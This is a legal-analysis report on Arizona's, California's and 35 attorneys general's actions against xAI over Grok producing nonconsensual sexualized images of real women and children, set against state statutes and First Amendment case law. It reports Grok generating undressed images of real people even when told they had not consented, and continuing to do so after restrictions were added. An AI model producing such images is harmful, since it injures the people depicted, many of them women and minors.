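Thomason also ruled that a jury would hear the case. In 2021 the legislature had approved a measure requiring a jury trial when the state sues over an unlawful practice. Google complained that someone had slipped the measure into another bill at the last minute, but Thomason said he could not examine how the legislature had passed it. In a similar trial, xAI would have to defend Grok's pictures before an Arizona jury, which is a strong reason to settle.

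Google agreed to settle Arizona's case for $85 million on 4 October 2022, less than three weeks before the trial was due to start. In *Attorney General Mark Brnovich Achieves Historic $85 Million Settlement with Google*, Brnovich's office called it the largest amount per capita that Google had paid in a case of this kind. It equals the maximum penalty of $10,000 each for 8,500 willful violations. Google could easily afford this. By Brnovich's figures, the company had made $135 billion from advertising in 2019, including hundreds of millions of dollars from ads shown in Arizona.

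Arizona's $85 million settlement with Google sent $77.25 million to the state's general fund and $7.75 million to the state's lawyers, according to the Star News Network's *Attorney General Mark Brnovich Achieves Historic Settlement with Google for 85 Million* (2022). That left nothing for the people Google had tracked. The case took four years from investigation to settlement, and Brnovich filed the suit about halfway through.

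### Whether the Act covers a free chatbot

Grok clearly counts as "merchandise" because section 44-1521, *Definitions*, extends the term to services and intangible things. Whether xAI sold it depends on when and where people used it. Until 8 or 9 January, anyone on X could have Grok's public account alter a photograph without paying. The account posted 4.4 million images in the nine days up to 8 January, so nearly all of the best-documented pictures come from the free period.

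For that period, the obvious route is to follow Thomason's reasoning. Arizona would argue that users gave X and xAI something other than money in return for the service, such as personal data for targeted advertising or material for training the model. It would need evidence of what the companies collected and what it was worth to them, which it could also seek through a civil investigative demand. But Thomason's ruling does not bind other judges, and he decided only that the state could try to prove its theory.

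Arizona could also rely on the Act's coverage of advertising, which does not require a completed sale. The Act's definition of an advertisement includes an attempt to persuade someone, "directly or indirectly", to "enter into any obligation" or acquire an interest in merchandise. Arizona could argue that xAI used free image tools to attract future subscribers, and that opening a free account creates an obligation because the user accepts xAI's terms. xAI would find it hard to deny that its terms create an obligation, because it sued Terry Wayne Harwood for breaking them.

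The move to paid access in January makes the state's case simpler from then on. When Grok's account told people that image editing was for paying subscribers and gave them a link, it was offering the feature for sale, and the Act's definition of a sale includes an "offer for sale". X made its "zero tolerance" statement on 14 January, several days after that change, so the state could connect the statement to a service that X was then selling. This argument is weaker for the more explicit pictures that people made on the separate app and website, which stayed free for longer.

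Even when a user paid for Grok, it is unclear who was deceived. Google's users gave up their location data because of what Google told them about it, so the alleged deception concerned the bargain itself. Someone who subscribed to Grok to digitally undress a classmate received the service he paid for. The classmate was harmed but may not have bought anything, and *Arizona*, a chapter in a legal reference work, quotes a description of the Act's purpose as eliminating unlawful practices in "merchant-consumer transactions".

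Arizona might do better to treat X as the product and the women who posted there as its customers. Many of the pictures were made from photographs that women had posted on X themselves. X gave them a service and arguably took their data in return. It told them in its rules that it banned nonconsensual intimate images. It then added a button that let strangers alter their photographs, without notifying the women or letting them opt out. A woman deciding whether to post a picture would want to know about the button, so the state could argue that X omitted a material fact.

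This theory would face Google's objection that nothing the company said or omitted after a customer bought a phone could have influenced the purchase. Thomason saw "some appeal" in that argument. X added the button in December 2025, long after most of its users had joined, so Arizona would have to argue that people renew their bargain with X each time they post. The theory also would not cover women who were never on X, or whose photographs a stranger copied from somewhere else. The state would have to rely on unfairness for them, and persuade a court that the Act protects people who are not the company's customers.

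### Where the investigation stands

By early December 2026, nearly eleven months after the announcement, no Arizona lawsuit against xAI had become public, and Mayes had not announced a finding, a settlement or an end to the investigation. Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico had all gone to court by then, though none of them had announced an investigation as early as Arizona did.

The delay alone is weak evidence of how strong the case is. Brnovich filed suit about two years after opening the Google investigation, and the confidentiality rule would hide any progress Mayes has made.

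Mayes, a Democrat, won a second term in November against Warren Petersen, the Republican president of the Arizona Senate. *Mayes has wide lead over Petersen in Arizona attorney general race* (Arizona Republic, 2026) showed Petersen well behind in the early count, and the Associated Press had called the race by the next day (Schutsky, 2026, *Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes wins reelection, Associated Press calls race*). A new attorney general could have dropped the investigation without explanation. Mayes now has time to finish it, even if it takes as long as the Google case did.

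Mayes has also sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT (*Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). On 14 October, three weeks before the election, she accused it of deceptive practices and of putting minors at risk (Filips, 2026, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*). ChatGPT has free and paid versions, so the case could give Arizona a ruling on free chatbots before Mayes decides what to do about Grok.

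## The demand letters from California and from 35 attorneys general

xAI received two public letters from state attorneys general in January 2026. Rob Bonta of California sent the first on 16 January, citing state laws and giving the company five days to respond. A week later, 35 attorneys general, including Arizona's Kris Mayes, jointly asked how xAI would stop Grok from producing nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Neither letter was a court order, so no judge could punish xAI merely for failing to answer.

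### California's cease-and-desist letter

Bonta announced an investigation into xAI on 14 January, the day X announced new limits on Grok's public account. He did not wait long to see whether the change worked. Two days later he sent a cease-and-desist letter, a written demand to stop conduct that the sender considers illegal. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) lists what he told the company to stop:

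- creating, disclosing or publicizing "digitized sexually explicit material" that shows a person who did not consent, or who was a minor when it was made;
- "facilitating or aiding and abetting" the creation or disclosure of such material;
- creating any image, including an AI-generated one, of someone who is or appears to be under 18 engaging in or simulating sexual conduct, or helping others to create or distribute it.

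Musk had already raised the defense that users were responsible for the pictures, and the words "facilitating or aiding and abetting" address it. Bonta could accuse xAI of creating the images if a court found that the company had made them through Grok, or of helping if the court found that users had made them.

Helping can be hard to prove because the law generally requires some awareness of what the other person is doing, and a company that offers an image editor does not know what each customer will make with it. Reuters' reporters told Grok that the people in their photographs had not consented, and it usually produced the images anyway. A court would still have to decide whether xAI knows something because a user typed it to a chatbot. Evidence of what xAI's managers knew would be simpler to use, and from 16 January that evidence includes Bonta's letter.

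In his announcement, Bonta was more definite about the law than about the facts. He said the listed acts violate California law, but he called the reported material "potentially illegal" and said that xAI "appears to be facilitating" its production on a large scale. His facts came mainly from news reports and an analysis of 20,000 Grok images. That is a reasonable basis for a demand two days into an investigation, but to prove a case he would need xAI's own records, or images and testimony from Californians.

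### The California laws Bonta cited

Civil Code section 1708.86 lets people sue over digitally made material that falsely shows them nude or in a sexual act. An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 extended it to those who facilitate or aid and abet such conduct, and allowed public prosecutors to bring cases, which previously only the person depicted could do. The timing helped Bonta because use of Grok to make images jumped on 31 December, the day before the amendment took effect. Most pictures from the week after Christmas, however, predate it.

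The section does not cover most of what researchers counted as "sexualized". A picture of a woman in an opaque bikini, for example, shows neither nudity nor a sexual act. The section also deals mainly with disclosure. When Grok's public account posted an altered photograph on X, xAI's own product showed it to everyone who read the thread. On the separate app, Grok returned the picture to the user who had asked for it, so xAI could argue that it disclosed nothing to anyone else. This argument could matter a great deal because the most explicit pictures came from the app and website.

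California Penal Code section 647(j)(4), part of the state's disorderly conduct law, makes it a misdemeanor in certain circumstances to distribute an intimate image of an identifiable person. Since 2025 it has covered realistic computer-generated images. Intimate body parts include those clearly visible through clothing, so some of the images Reuters saw Grok produce of people in translucent bikinis could qualify, although images of people in ordinary bikinis would not.

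The prosecution must also show that the distributor knew or should have known that the image would cause serious emotional distress, and that the person shown suffered it. A computer-generated image must also look authentic to a reasonable person. xAI could argue that nobody would mistake a picture for a real photograph when they see it posted by Grok's account below a user's request. That argument is weaker once somebody reposts the picture elsewhere without the request.

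**Penal Code sections 311 and following** set out California's crimes involving obscene material and sexual images of children. Since the start of 2025, the provisions on children have also covered digitally altered and AI-generated material. Many states have made similar changes, often specifying that the law applies whether or not a real child was used to make the image, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*. The California sections require an image to show sexual conduct, which includes displaying a child's genitals to arouse the viewer. A picture of a child in a swimsuit would not usually meet that definition. The reported images of children engaged in sexual activity, which Bonta's announcement also mentioned, would meet it much more easily.

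**Business and Professions Code section 17200** begins California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, the attorney general can treat a business's breach of almost any other law as a breach of this one. Bonta could therefore use the criminal provisions on intimate images and child abuse material in a civil case, where the state has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. A criminal prosecutor would have to prove the same facts beyond reasonable doubt.

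California's law also avoids the main weakness of Arizona's, because Bonta would need to show only a business practice, not a connection between a free chatbot and a sale or advertisement. He could argue that letting strangers generate pictures of real women in bikinis was "unfair" even where no specific law forbade the pictures. Courts can impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, a quarter of Arizona's maximum, so 10,000 violations would cost xAI up to $25 million. As in Arizona, the total would depend on what a court counted as one violation.

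### How xAI responded to California

Bonta gave xAI five days, until 21 January, to confirm what it was doing about the images. On 17 February, nearly four weeks after the deadline, he was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office was in discussions with xAI at the time.

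Bonta told Reuters that xAI had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers generate some sexualized content. He may have meant sexual pictures of invented adults, which xAI openly offers and the laws he cited do not generally forbid. If he meant pictures of real people, he was accusing xAI of continuing the conduct he had told it to stop. Reuters' tests in late January make the second reading at least plausible, because Grok was still producing sexualized pictures of the reporters. xAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

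xAI had presented its restrictions as the solution. It announced them two days before Bonta's letter, as Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026) noted, and one of them blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing wherever such images were illegal. Bonta's letter put xAI on notice of what California considers illegal. It could not settle whether the block should cover ordinary bikini pictures there, because the laws he cited do not clearly forbid them.

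Bonta also said in February that stopping would not excuse xAI's past conduct. He was right on the law, because a court can impose civil penalties for violations that have already ended. Even a complete fix would therefore not have closed the investigation. This gives xAI a reason to be careful about what it puts in writing, since a detailed account of its fixes could become evidence of what had been wrong.

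Bonta's office was meanwhile hiring, and he told Reuters that he was "beefing up" its expertise through a program for AI oversight, accountability and regulation. California's legislature was considering a bill that would require such a program. Investigating Grok takes people who can read system prompts and usage logs, and few state law offices employ many of them.

Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, still listed the case as under investigation in April. In May a coalition of advocacy groups welcomed Bonta's investigation but called on attorneys general to act more urgently. Like Mayes, Bonta can demand evidence from a company before suing it. California law lets him issue investigative subpoenas, which, unlike the letter, a court can enforce if xAI refuses to comply.

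### Who signed the joint letter

The attorneys general of Connecticut, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Utah, two Democrats and two Republicans, led the joint letter of 23 January. In all, the attorneys general of 31 states signed it, along with those of the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands. The three most populous states, California, Texas and Florida, did not sign.

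Some of the organizing had begun before the Grok images appeared. North Carolina's Jeff Jackson and Utah's Derek Brown formed a bipartisan task force on AI in 2025, which first met the week before the letter, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026). In August 2025, 47 attorneys general also wrote to search engines and payment companies, asking them to make nonconsensual deepfakes harder to find and to profit from.

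Press reports disagreed about how many attorneys general were involved, when they wrote and what they had done. WIRED counted at least 37 who were taking action against xAI. Social Media Today, drawing on WIRED's article, implied that they belonged to a single group. The letter has 35 signatories, and Bonta, who acted alone, brings the total to 36, so WIRED must have counted at least one other official who had not signed. Mayes signed the letter and also ran her own investigation, so she is already among the 35.

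The letter's reported date varies because states announced it on different days. Connecticut, North Carolina and Wisconsin announced it on Friday 23 January, while Michigan, Oklahoma and Pennsylvania waited until Monday 26 January. PhillyVoice's *Pa., N.J. attorneys general join push to halt nonconsensual sexual deepfakes* (2026) gives the later date as the day of signing.

Legal Reader's *Attorneys General Sue xAI After Grok Caught Generating Child Porn* (2026) made a more serious mistake. It reported that the 35 attorneys general had filed a lawsuit and had told xAI what it must do "for litigation to end", but there was no litigation. The article cites announcements from New York and Pennsylvania, and Pennsylvania's describes only a letter. None of the signatories is known to have sued xAI over the images until Virginia and Oregon did ten months later.

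### Whether undressing people was "a feature, not a bug"

The attorneys general argued that xAI had designed Grok in a way that invited people to misuse it to make sexual images. CNHI's *Pa.'s Sunday joins AGs call on Musk's xAI to disable chatbot* quotes the main passage. They wrote that while states and technology companies had worked for several years to curtail "nudify" tools, xAI had "purposefully developed" text models for explicit exchanges, given its image models a "spicy mode", and repeatedly used these abilities to sell Grok. They concluded that Grok's ability to undress people without their consent "appeared to be a feature, not a bug."

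Several states' announcements quote the same sentence with "appears" instead of "appeared". CNHI's past tense fits the rest of the passage and allows that xAI's January restrictions may have changed the product. With "appears", the attorneys general accuse xAI of still offering the ability on purpose.

The argument moves rather quickly from explicit content to content made without consent. A company can decide to sell sexual pictures of invented adults without wanting anyone to make nude images of a classmate, and xAI's rules forbade pornographic depictions of real people. "Spicy mode" therefore shows that xAI wanted Grok to produce sexual material, but not that it wanted people depicted without their consent. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* also reads the letter narrowly, saying that the attorneys general did not accuse xAI of designing its product for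 malicious purposes, but expected reasonable oversight once it knew of the harm.

Other facts support a stronger version. The companies chose to add the "Edit Image" button to photographs that other people had posted, without an opt-out. They also stood to gain from the attention. PhillyVoice reports that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the network had its highest engagement ever over four days in early January, although his figure does not show how much came from Grok's images.

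Musk objected that other apps could do the same and that regulators were not pursuing them as vigorously. The attorneys general acknowledged in writing that other companies were also responsible for allowing such images. According to Social Media Today, they singled out xAI because its size made it a market leader and because it was the only major AI laboratory to have connected these tools directly to a social network with hundreds of millions of users. The steps it took would therefore "establish industry benchmarks".

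Musk was right that there were many other tools. A letter that UltraViolet (2026), a women's advocacy group, sent with 53 other organizations in May cites research by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which in late January found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make women in photographs appear naked or scantily clad. But users of those apps had to publish the results themselves, whereas Grok's account posted its images in the woman's own thread.

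### The meeting with xAI and the question of progress

Some of the attorneys general met xAI's representatives in the days before they sent the letter. Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday attended and then helped write the letter, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026). He said he was encouraged by the company's willingness to listen. In the letter, the attorneys general thanked xAI for the meeting and acknowledged that it had introduced "measures intended to prevent" such images, but they doubted that these had completely solved the problem.

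In their announcements, the states went a little further, saying that the measures appeared to have reduced the volume of images. AI Forensics' results support that claim for Grok's public account but not for the separate app and website. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026) is the most guarded about the company's efforts. It says that xAI "has indicated" that it took such measures, while other states present them as fact.

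Neither letter can have caused the improvement, because xAI made its known changes to X between 8 and 14 January, before Bonta sent his letter and well before the 35 attorneys general sent theirs. Bonta's investigation began on the day of the broadest restrictions, but foreign governments had already blocked Grok or demanded answers by then, so it is impossible to say how much difference California made.

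### The four demands and what became of them

The 35 attorneys general asked xAI to explain how it would do four things. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* says they wanted the answers "immediately", but the states' announcements give no due date. No written reply from xAI has become public.

The attorneys general demanded that xAI make Grok unable to produce nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. They asked xAI to do more than put the tool behind a paywall, according to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*. xAI has met this demand only in part. In Reuters' second round of tests, within a week of the letter, Grok still produced sexualized pictures in most cases. By 19 March xAI had limited Grok Imagine to paying subscribers on the app and website too, the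 kind of step the attorneys general had said was not enough. Grok refused some requests in tests later in the year, but nobody has shown that it can no longer produce such images.

xAI may be unable to meet this demand if it is read literally. A model that can draw a nude adult and edit a photograph can in principle combine the two, and a determined user may find a way around any filter. xAI could remove sexual content from Grok or stop it from editing photographs of people, but either change would also block lawful uses. A court would more likely ask whether xAI's safeguards were reasonable, and could compare Grok with ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused requests in Reuters' tests.

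The attorneys general demanded that xAI remove existing images, complaining that X had failed to honor users' requests to take down nonconsensual content. By Kelley Drye's account, they told xAI that it had to do more than disable the tools because it had let them "run rampant for a time". Removal concerns the people already harmed, whom a better filter would not help. WIRED still found sexualized deepfakes of famous women on Grok in June, five months after the January demand, so xAI had not fully met it. By then, the federal Take It Down Act required platforms to remove such images on request, which gave part of the demand legal force that it lacked at first.

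One demand was that xAI suspend users who had made such images and report them to the authorities where appropriate. This demand suited xAI best because it fits the company's position that "bad actors" were to blame, and the company can point to more action on it than on the other demands. xAI has since sued one user, Terry Wayne Harwood, and reported suspending more than 50,000 accounts over material involving children, though most of the people in the pictures were adult women.

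**Let X users block Grok.** The attorneys general asked X to let users control whether Grok could edit their content. Social Media Today reports that they wanted, at a minimum, an easy way for users to stop Grok's account from responding to their posts or editing their images at someone else's request. X's restrictions of 8 to 14 January did not include such a control. This would be the easiest of the four demands for an outsider to check, since anyone with an account could look for the setting and test it.

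It would also have been the narrowest protection. Unless X made blocking the default, a woman would have to know the setting existed and turn it on before a stranger found her photograph. Someone could still save the picture and upload it to Grok's app, and the setting would not protect people who were not on X. But it would directly address the complaint that X had added the editing button without asking the people whose pictures it affected.

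### What a letter can do without a court

Acting together gives the 35 attorneys general no extra power to give orders to a company, because each can demand documents or sue only under the law of their own state or territory. Kelley Drye noted at the time that most of the signatories had not announced a formal investigation and were using the "power of the pen and press". It added that such letters can draw attention to a problem even when an attorney general has no clear way to sue.

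The press coverage was certainly useful to the attorneys general, but a letter also creates legal evidence that a company was warned, which the company cannot easily undo. Many consumer-protection laws impose penalties, or higher ones, when a company knew or should have known that it was doing wrong. After 23 January, xAI could not credibly claim that it didn't know officials in most of the country thought Grok's safeguards were inadequate. If a state later sued over pictures that Grok made in February, its lawyers could show the court the letter and ask what the company had done since receiving it.

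William Tong of Connecticut said the attorneys general were also "prepared to pursue all available legal remedies" if the abuse continued, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Demands Action from xAI* (2026). The threat was more believable because the attorneys general came from both parties, so xAI could not easily dismiss it as a Democratic campaign against Musk. Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma, a Republican, quoted the letter's point that a company investing "tens of billions of dollars" in AI has to devote enough resources to obeying the law, according to the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children* (2026).

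Signing the joint letter did not commit any attorney general to act on its threat, which is probably one reason so many signed. A joint letter requires little of each office, and officials who disagree about what their own laws cover can still sign it because they don't have to choose one legal theory. The 35 wrote to xAI of "serious concerns" that Grok's images might violate state and federal laws, whereas Bonta cited particular sections and told the company to stop. Three of the 35 states and territories, Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico, had sued by early December 2026.

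Advocacy groups wanted more than letters from the start. In January, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, urged officials to open investigations "immediately and publicly". He pointed out that regulators in India, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe had already begun to act, and asked, "If this does not lead to regulatory action, what will?" (Winters, 2026). In May, UltraViolet and its partners told the attorneys general that there was "no more space for letters and meetings", and said that technology companies had disregarded both the joint letter to xAI and the letters of August 2025.

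UltraViolet's letter is stronger evidence of the groups' frustration than of what xAI had done. Most of its details concern Apple and Google, which the groups wanted the states to pursue for distributing "nudify" apps and profiting from them. It also describes CCDH's three million pictures as "sexual deepfakes", although that estimate includes pictures of invented people. Still, by May the attorneys general had not announced that xAI had met any of their four demands, and without a subpoena or a lawsuit they could not force it to answer.

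To go further, a signatory needed a law that Grok's images had broken, and some had already pointed to one. When the Washington State Attorney General announced the joint letter, he added that his state prohibits disclosing fabricated intimate images without consent, and that its ban on child sexual abuse material also covers fabricated depictions. The Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cited a Michigan law that criminalizes spreading pornographic deepfakes and lets the people shown in them sue.

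## State laws on child abuse images and nonconsensual intimate images

In January, Washington and Michigan cited two kinds of laws, one on sexual images of children and the other on intimate images shared without consent. Arizona has both, and its legislature amended them in 2025, several months before the surge of Grok images, to cover pictures made with AI. These laws work reasonably well against a person who makes or shares such a picture. They are much harder to use against the company that supplied the tool, because a prosecutor must prove what the company knew or intended. They also don't cover most pictures of adults in bikinis, which made up much of what Grok posted.

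### Arizona's law on sexual images of children

The more serious offense is in section 13-3553, *Sexual exploitation of a minor*. A prosecutor has to prove that:

- the defendant did one of the listed acts, such as duplicating, distributing, exhibiting, receiving, electronically transmitting or possessing a picture;
- the picture shows a minor in "exploitive exhibition or other sexual conduct";
- the defendant acted knowingly.

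The prosecutor does not have to show that the defendant published the picture or meant to hurt anyone. The crime is a class 2 felony, the second most serious class in Arizona, and a separate sentencing law applies if the child is under 15.

Section 13-3551 defines the key terms. "Exploitive exhibition" means the actual or simulated showing of a person's genitals, pubic area or rectal area to stimulate the viewer sexually. "Sexual conduct" means any of a list of acts, but a simulated act counts only if the picture depicts the genitals or rectal area. The law therefore does not cover an ordinary picture of a child in a swimsuit, even if a stranger made it with Grok for his own gratification.

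Arizona extended these definitions to AI images through House Bill 2678, which Governor Katie Hobbs signed on 12 May 2025. Its sponsor, Julie Willoughby, had learned of the gap in 2017 from Chandler police who investigate internet crimes against children, according to Kupper (2025). According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, a "visual depiction" now includes an image that someone created or modified with AI, and a "minor" now includes a depiction that is "indistinguishable from an actual minor". The test is whether a viewer would reasonably conclude that the picture shows a real child, so the prosecutor does not have to identify the child or prove that one exists.

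The legislature did not add "generating" to the list of forbidden acts, which still begins with recording, filming and photographing. The omission probably matters little, because a user who has Grok generate an illegal picture also receives and possesses it, and a company that returns the picture to the user transmits it electronically.

The new definitions took effect in September 2025. Childhelp's *Arizona takes a stand* describes the first indictments under them, announced by the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which alleges that a local man used AI to put a real child's face onto explicit images. The defendant is a user, and a county prosecutor brought the case, as is usual in most states. Section 13-3553 does not give the child or the parents a right to sue.

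### Arizona's law on intimate images

Section 13-1425, *Unlawful disclosure of images*, applies to pictures of adults as well as children. The prosecutor has to show that the defendant intentionally disclosed an image that shows an identifiable person nude or in specific sexual activities, and did so "with the intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce" that person.

For a genuine photograph, the prosecutor must also show that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. *Senate Bill 1462* (2025), which Hobbs approved ten days before the bill on child images, extended the law to fabricated pictures and dropped the privacy requirement for most of them. The requirement would have made little sense for a woman who never posed nude, because she had no private moment for the law to protect. The fabricated picture must still "reasonably appear to be an actual image" of her.

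The section punishes disclosing an image but not creating one, so a man who uses an AI tool to make a nude picture of a colleague and shows it to nobody does not break it. Disclosing a genuine image electronically is a class 4 felony, while disclosing a fabricated one is only a class 1 misdemeanor. It is unclear from the text which rule applies when a fabricated image is disclosed electronically, though the one written specifically for fabricated images seems the more natural choice.

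Online services are exempt for content "wholly provided by another party", such as a picture made elsewhere that a user posts on a network. Whether the exemption would protect xAI depends on who counts as the maker of a Grok image, a question that also arises under the federal Section 230. The word "wholly" helps the state's case because Grok contributed at least part of the picture.

Section 13-1425 doesn't let the person in the picture sue, but another Arizona law does. Section 16-1023, *Digital impersonation of candidate or other person*, is in the state's election code but is open to any citizen of Arizona. A court must rule within two working days on a request for a preliminary declaration that a picture is a digital impersonation. To get damages or an order against the publisher, the plaintiff has to meet a longer list of conditions:

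- the picture shows her in a sexual act, or with unclothed breasts, buttocks or genitals, and also appeals to prurient interests and offends local community standards;
- she was not a public figure;
- the publisher actually knew that the picture was a digital impersonation, or learned this and failed to take reasonable corrective action within 21 days.

The 21-day rule would help a woman who, like the student known as Maddie, complained to X and got no answer. However, the law covers only pictures created to deceive viewers into thinking they were authentic. When Grok's account posts an altered photograph directly below a request to alter it, nobody appears to be trying to pass it off as real. The law also exempts online services that publish information supplied by someone else, and it gives the attorney general no role.

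### Real and invented children under the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits how far states can extend these laws. It protects most sexual images but not obscenity, which the Supreme Court defined in *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value taken as a whole.

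In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court allowed states to ban sexual images of children whether or not they are obscene. New York had convicted a man who sold an undercover officer two films of young boys. A recent appeals court opinion, published by LAW.co as *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), lists the Court's reasons for upholding the law: the images are a permanent record of a child's abuse, their circulation makes the harm worse, selling them gives abusers a financial motive, and whatever value they have is negligible. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court used similar reasoning to let states punish people for possessing such images even at home.

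Most of that reasoning assumes a real child. In 1996, Congress banned images that appeared to show a minor in sexual conduct, including computer-made images that involved no child. The Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government had argued that abusers could use such images to seduce children, that the images encouraged abuse, and that prosecutors could not tell them from real ones. The Court answered that the government may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

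Neither of these rulings covers an altered photograph of a real child. The 1996 law had a separate provision on "morphing", which means editing innocent pictures of real children so that the children appear to be engaged in sexual acts. Nobody had challenged that provision, so the Court did not decide whether it was valid, but it said that such pictures "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to those in *Ferber*. The North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026), a memorandum for legislators, cites federal appeals rulings from 2005, 2011 and 2012 and concludes that courts have consistently treated altered images of an identifiable child as child pornography.

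AI has not yet changed these lines. Federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, with using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children, and with sending some to a minor. They conceded that the images in the charges showed no actual child, but they relied on a federal law against obscene images of minors that does not require the child to exist. On 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled that the government could not prosecute him for possessing the images at home. The Supreme Court had protected private possession of obscene material in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), and in 2002 it had rejected the same arguments the government made in this case. The judges had "some concerns" about where the precedents draw the line but said that only the Supreme Court could move it, and one judge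 wrote separately to ask for the Court's guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026).

The ruling is narrow. Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor. In January 2026, a federal court in Florida refused to extend the same protection to a man who had AI images on the phone he was carrying in a diner (National Association of Attorneys General, *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, 2026). In an earlier case about anime pictures, another federal appeals court held that obscene images have no First Amendment protection "regardless of whether the images depict real or fictional children" (Hall Approved, *United States v. Eddie Seaton*). The protection for wholly invented images is therefore strongest when they are not obscene, or when someone keeps obscene ones at home.

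This leaves part of Arizona's 2025 amendment open to challenge, because it covers pictures of invented children if they are realistic enough, even if they are not obscene. Arizona could argue that its test, "indistinguishable from an actual minor", is stricter than the one in the 1996 law, but the Supreme Court knew in 2002 that some virtual images might look real and still struck down that law's ban. The amendment is much less open to challenge when applied to photographs of real children that Grok's users altered. xAI also could not use the privacy of the home to defend pictures that Grok's account posted in public.

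No First Amendment exception like the one in *Ferber* specifically covers nonconsensual images of adults, so a court could require the state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Arizona's intent-to-harm requirement makes its law easier to defend under that test but harder to use against a company.

### Three edited photographs

The results differ sharply for three kinds of picture that users sought from Grok.

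| Photograph | Arizona offense | Is the picture covered? | Main difficulty in convicting xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult edited into a bikini | Unlawful disclosure (13-1425) | Usually not | The picture does not show nudity |
| An adult edited to appear nude | Unlawful disclosure (13-1425) | Yes, if it looks real and the person is identifiable | Intent to harm the person shown |
| A real child edited into a sexual pose | Sexual exploitation of a minor (13-3553) | Yes, if it meets the definition of exhibition or sexual conduct | Knowledge of the picture |

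A picture of an adult in a bikini falls outside section 13-1425, Arizona's intimate-image law, even if the woman objected or the user wanted to humiliate her, because it does not show nudity as the law defines it. The law takes its definition from section 11-811, on county zoning, which defines nudity in order to regulate strip clubs and adult bookstores. The first definition there is the appearance of the anus, the genitals, or the female breast below a point just above the areola. The zoning law has a separate word, "seminude", for someone whose clothing covers no more than the genitals, the pubic region and that part of the breast. Many bikinis would fit that description, but the intimate-image law does not use the word.

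It is less clear whether the intimate-image law covers pictures of people in transparent bikinis. The law adopts only the first of the zoning law's definitions of nudity. The second, a state of dress that "fails to opaquely cover" the same parts of the body, describes some of the pictures Reuters saw Grok produce. A prosecutor could argue that a body part visible through fabric has still made an "appearance", but xAI could reply that the legislature could have adopted the second definition too and did not. California's criminal law does cover body parts visible through clothing.

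If a user has Grok make a realistic nude of an identifiable woman and posts it to humiliate her, the user has probably committed the misdemeanor. The case against xAI is harder. The picture was displayed and published when Grok's public account posted it, which meets the law's definition of disclosure. Even for the separate app, the state could point out that the law counts delivery to a mobile device as disclosure by electronic means. But the prosecutor would also have to prove that xAI intended to harm that woman, and a company that wanted subscribers and attention may have been indifferent to her, which would not meet the requirement. A user's statement that he wants to degrade the person, like the ones Reuters reporters made in their tests, is evidence only of the user's intent.

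The law on child images avoids this problem because it does not require intent to harm. A realistic picture of a real child that shows the genitals for sexual stimulation meets the definition, and *Ferber* and the rulings on morphing support a prosecution. Ashley St. Clair's allegation about photographs of her at 14 raises a question of timing, because Arizona's law defines a minor as someone who was under 18 when the depiction was "created, adapted or modified", and she was an adult when Grok allegedly altered the pictures. A prosecutor could argue that the original photograph was created when she was a child, or rely on the rule that a depiction indistinguishable from a real minor is enough.

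"Sexual pose" is too loose a description for a criminal charge, because the pose alone may not be enough if the child is clothed and the picture does not display the areas of the body listed in the law. Officials sometimes fail to separate sexualized images of children from images that meet the legal definition. The attorneys general's association, for example, writes that the roughly 23,000 images in CCDH's estimate "constituted child sexual abuse material", although CCDH applied no legal test.

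### Proving what xAI knew

To convict xAI of sexual exploitation of a minor, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company knowingly transmitted or possessed an illegal picture. A user who requests such a picture knows what he asked for, but xAI's employees probably saw almost none of the millions of requests before Grok answered them.

The warnings from civil society groups and attorneys general are good evidence that xAI knew of the general risk that Grok would produce illegal pictures. But a criminal charge has to concern particular pictures, and knowing the general risk is different from knowing about a particular picture. The state could argue that xAI knew about a picture because its software processed the request for it. That would be a bold argument in a criminal case, because Grok is not an employee and its output does not show that it understood the picture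 as a person would.

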